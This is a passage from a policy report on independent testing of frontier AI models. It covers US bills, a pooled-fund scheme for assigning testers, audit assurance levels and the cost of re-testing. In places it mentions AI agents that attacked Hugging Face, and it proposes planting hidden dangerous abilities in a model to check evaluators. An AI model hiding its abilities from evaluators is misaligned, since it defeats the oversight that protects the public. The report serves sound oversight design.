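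Unless the final law assigns a tester to each model, developers will be able to choose whichever licensed tester they prefer. Another weakness of the earlier draft was that it protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, so a careless tester would have faced little legal risk.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about audits, which could prevent other states from copying Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would allow stricter state laws, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

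The bill has little time left before this Congress ends in January. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues say it is unclear what the new Democratic majorities will do about AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring, both parties are interested in legislation, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

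For now, the nearest thing to a national policy on outside testers is the accord President Trump presented to AI executives at the White House on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company can apparently meet it with evaluators it chose itself, since OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

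| Measure | Must developers accept a test? | Who approves testers? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody in advance | Law |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | Law |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Department of Consumer Protection | Law, as a pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Yes, every six months | Commerce Department | Not passed |
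| White House accord | No | Nobody | Signed, voluntary |

### One model's journey through a pooled fund

None of the enacted measures takes the choice of tester away from the developer, but Kalkar and colleagues propose a system that would. One body would approve the testers and inspect their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers, then select and pay a tester for each job. The main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies and collects fees required by law.

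Suppose a developer called Northgate is about to release a model called Kestrel, and the law requires a test of whether Kestrel could help a novice make a pathogen. Northgate has already paid $15 million into the fund for the year. The amount depends on the company's size and how much testing its models are likely to need, and a bad result won't change it.

The administrator invites bids from testers approved for biological work. Each bidder submits a plan with its methods, the version of Kestrel it will test, the access it needs and its price. One asks for $800,000 but has no suitable biologist, so the selection committee rejects it before comparing prices. The other two ask for $1.5 million and $1.8 million. The committee picks the $1.8 million bid because the other bidder tested Northgate's last two models and the rules favour rotation. Northgate may object if it can document a conflict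 of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't nominate a replacement.

The tester asks for a version of Kestrel without safeguards and for records of the biology data used in training. Northgate supplies the model but offers only a summary of the records. The tester considers the summary inadequate, so the dispute goes to an arbitration authority, which makes a binding ruling that the tester may read the records in a secure room at Northgate's offices. If Northgate still refused, it would not pass by withholding information, because the tester could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

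With the safeguards back on, Kestrel gives dangerous help on 12 of 200 requests. Northgate changes its filters and argues that 5 of the 12 answers were harmless. The tester tries the new filters and checks whether the change has opened other gaps. A panel of approved testers who had no part in the original work reviews the five disputed answers, and a reserve within the fund pays for the review. Any remaining disagreement goes on the record.

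The administrator pays the tester in stages, for collecting the data, delivering the evidence and submitting the report. It never sees the findings, so it can't reward a convenient one. The reports then go out in tiers:

- Northgate and the body that approves testers get everything. A regulator or court gets it too if the findings call for action.
- The arbitration authority and the review panel see only what they need to settle their disputes.
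- A company that has built a product on Kestrel learns how the model performs in that product, without Northgate's trade secrets.
- Standards bodies and lawmakers get anonymous findings combined from many tests.
- The public gets a statement of what the tester examined, the overall result and its limits.

Northgate has paid for the test, but it didn't choose the tester and can't dismiss the tester or block the result. This arrangement would remove the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's old pollution audits and many credit ratings.

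Speed is a bigger problem. If bidding takes four weeks, arbitration three, testing five and the final disputes four, the report on Kestrel will take 16 weeks. At one release every two months, Northgate would by then have released Kestrel's successor and be close to releasing another model. Kalkar and colleagues set no deadline for arbitration. The administrator could save time by assigning a tester to each developer for two years, with standard access terms agreed in advance. The tester would get to know the company better, which would help with testing but might also make the tester more sympathetic to the company.

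The findings also would not automatically affect Kestrel's release. Kalkar and colleagues call them "evidence, not verdicts" and leave the decision to regulators, courts and buyers. If no regulator has power over the release, Northgate could still release Kestrel after a damning report.

The design gives less protection from politicians than from developers. The administrator has its own governors but sits within the approving body, so a government that controlled that body might be able to influence both. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the approving body could sit outside government to protect it from political shifts. Being outside government has given the PCAOB only limited protection. It is legally private, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and forced out its chair in 2021 and again in 2025, each time after a change of president.

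### Grading the audit

Kalkar and colleagues argue that current IVO laws focus too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday harm. Their rule that a finding covers only the uses examined makes sense for everyday products, because the same model may be safe for drafting emails but unfair when screening job applicants. But it works poorly for some of the gravest dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any product, and a test of Kestrel as a biology tutor would not cover an unreleased version that Northgate's engineers were using.

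Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how much confidence a reader can have in the conclusions. AAL-1 is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

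The grades would make current arrangements easier to compare. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than an Illinois audit based mainly on company documents would be. But readers could easily mistake the level for a safety rating, even though an AAL-2 audit may conclude, with good evidence, that a company is dangerously careless.

Both proposals include a body like the PCAOB to supervise the testers. In Brundage and colleagues' plan, the government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, which could create demand for audits without a law binding every developer. They do not settle how to keep auditors from depending on their clients for money, and the pooled fund is one answer. A government could combine the two plans, with the fund choosing the auditor and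 each report stating its assurance level.

### Too few testers, with too much in common

Either plan needs more testers than exist. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, and METR is already working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose six organisations were good enough to test frontier models. The proposed ban on working for two developers at once might require a separate tester for each of the five major American developers, which would leave only one to check the other five testers' work. A less drastic rule would separate teams within a testing organisation. METR does this at Anthropic, where researchers outside the embedded team have no access to its work.

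The pooled fund would set aside grants for training and new testing organisations. The grants would take years to have much effect, and until then a government might have to approve testers it had doubts about or leave some models untested.

Private testers, like government ones, have a lot in common with the people they test. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, who fear a "monoculture" of evaluators and developers' staff. Assigning testers at random would not help if all the candidates think alike.

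A government can also test the testers. Forensic laboratories sometimes mix samples with known answers into analysts' real cases without telling them which are which. Kalkar and colleagues want something similar for AI evaluators. An agency could train an open-weight model to hide a dangerous ability and see which testers found it. That would expose weak elicitation, whether from a lack of skill or effort. It would be a poorer check on favouritism, because a tester has no reason to protect a model that doesn't belong to a client.

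### How much checking would keep testers honest?

Testers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and a government can offset it by repeating some of their tests. The amount of re-testing it needs depends on what a tester stands to gain or lose. Let *G* be the gain from softening a report, *L* the value of the official approval the tester would lose if caught, and *c* the chance that a re-test exposes a softened report. Softening stops being profitable when the share of reports the government re-tests exceeds

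*G* / (*cL*).

Suppose a softened report brings a tester $2 million in repeat business, government approval is worth $10 million in future profit to the tester, and a re-test exposes a softened report half the time. The government would then have to re-test more than 40% of reports to make softening unprofitable. With 30 reports a year, that is at least 12 re-tests. At $750,000 each, the upper limit estimated earlier for the average American government evaluation, they would cost $9 million, or nearly all of CAISI's yearly budget.

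A fund that assigned testers, instead of letting developers choose them, would remove most of the repeat business a developer can offer. If the most a developer could still offer was a favour worth $250,000, the government would need to re-test just over 5% of reports, or about two a year. That is much less checking than it would need if developers chose their testers.

The threat of losing approval also has to be credible. An agency with only six qualified testers might be unwilling to remove one. If testers expected it to do so in only half of the cases it exposed, the government would have to re-test 80% of reports in the first example instead of 40%. Smaller penalties, such as a year without new assignments, might be more credible.

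The agencies that would approve testers are not well prepared to do so. Connecticut has given the job to the department that licenses plumbers and pharmacists. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Commerce Department would license testers, and CAISSI, whose leadership is unsettled, would develop the standards. An agency that can't run a frontier evaluation itself will struggle to judge whether a well-written report reflects careful testing.

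Inspectors can find many problems even in the work of licensed professionals, as they have in accounting. The PCAOB reported that in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. It deliberately inspects many risky audits, so the rate for all audits was probably lower. Companies still choose and pay these auditors. For AI evaluations, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the approving body inspect a random sample, along with high-stakes evaluations and those that attract credible complaints.

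### Who would gain from a market for testing?

Many of the people who propose private testing work in it. AVERI, the organisation that Brundage runs to promote auditing, endorsed the Illinois law. Kalkar and her colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, want IVOs to do more testing of AI in everyday use. Two of them run FRAME, a project that develops methods for such testing. More testing of this kind would also enlarge the market, since most large organisations now use AI and only a few companies develop frontier models.

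They disclose the connection to FRAME, and parts of their plan would work against a consultancy that wanted to grow. Testers could not seek work from developers or sell advice to the companies they tested. A government should be more suspicious of a proposal that makes testing compulsory but lets testers sell other services to the same clients than of this one.

The developer Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under that law, an independent tester could report a serious danger below that threshold and the government would not act.

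### What the state has to do itself

A government that relies on private testers still has to decide which models and dangers they must examine, and what happens after a bad result. Testers who choose what to examine may favour the problems they know how to measure or can charge most for. If developers decide how to respond to a bad result, they could ignore the dangers the government paid testers to find. The government also needs to receive the full reports directly from testers, because developers could delay passing on the worst ones.

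Testing also has to cover classified threats. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend that by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

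Gottheimer is promoting his own bill, and clearances are less of an obstacle than he suggests, since the staff of federal research centres already have them. But the government would still have to decide which secrets to share. It could keep most of them to itself by dividing the work. A private tester would collect a model's answers about nerve agents, and cleared officials would judge them without telling the tester which steps were right. The officials would also need to add some questions of their own, because a tester without secret information might never ask about the step that worried them most.

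The state therefore needs a technical team even if private firms do most of the testing, just as it needs one when a contractor such as Scale AI writes its benchmarks. Twenty-five specialists paid $195,000 each, the limit on ordinary pay at UK AISI, would cost about $4.9 million a year. Two re-tests would add at most $1.5 million, so CAISI could probably supervise a pooled fund on its present budget of $10 million, excluding any classified work. If developers kept choosing their own testers, the 12 re-tests in the earlier example would bring the total to about $13.9 million.
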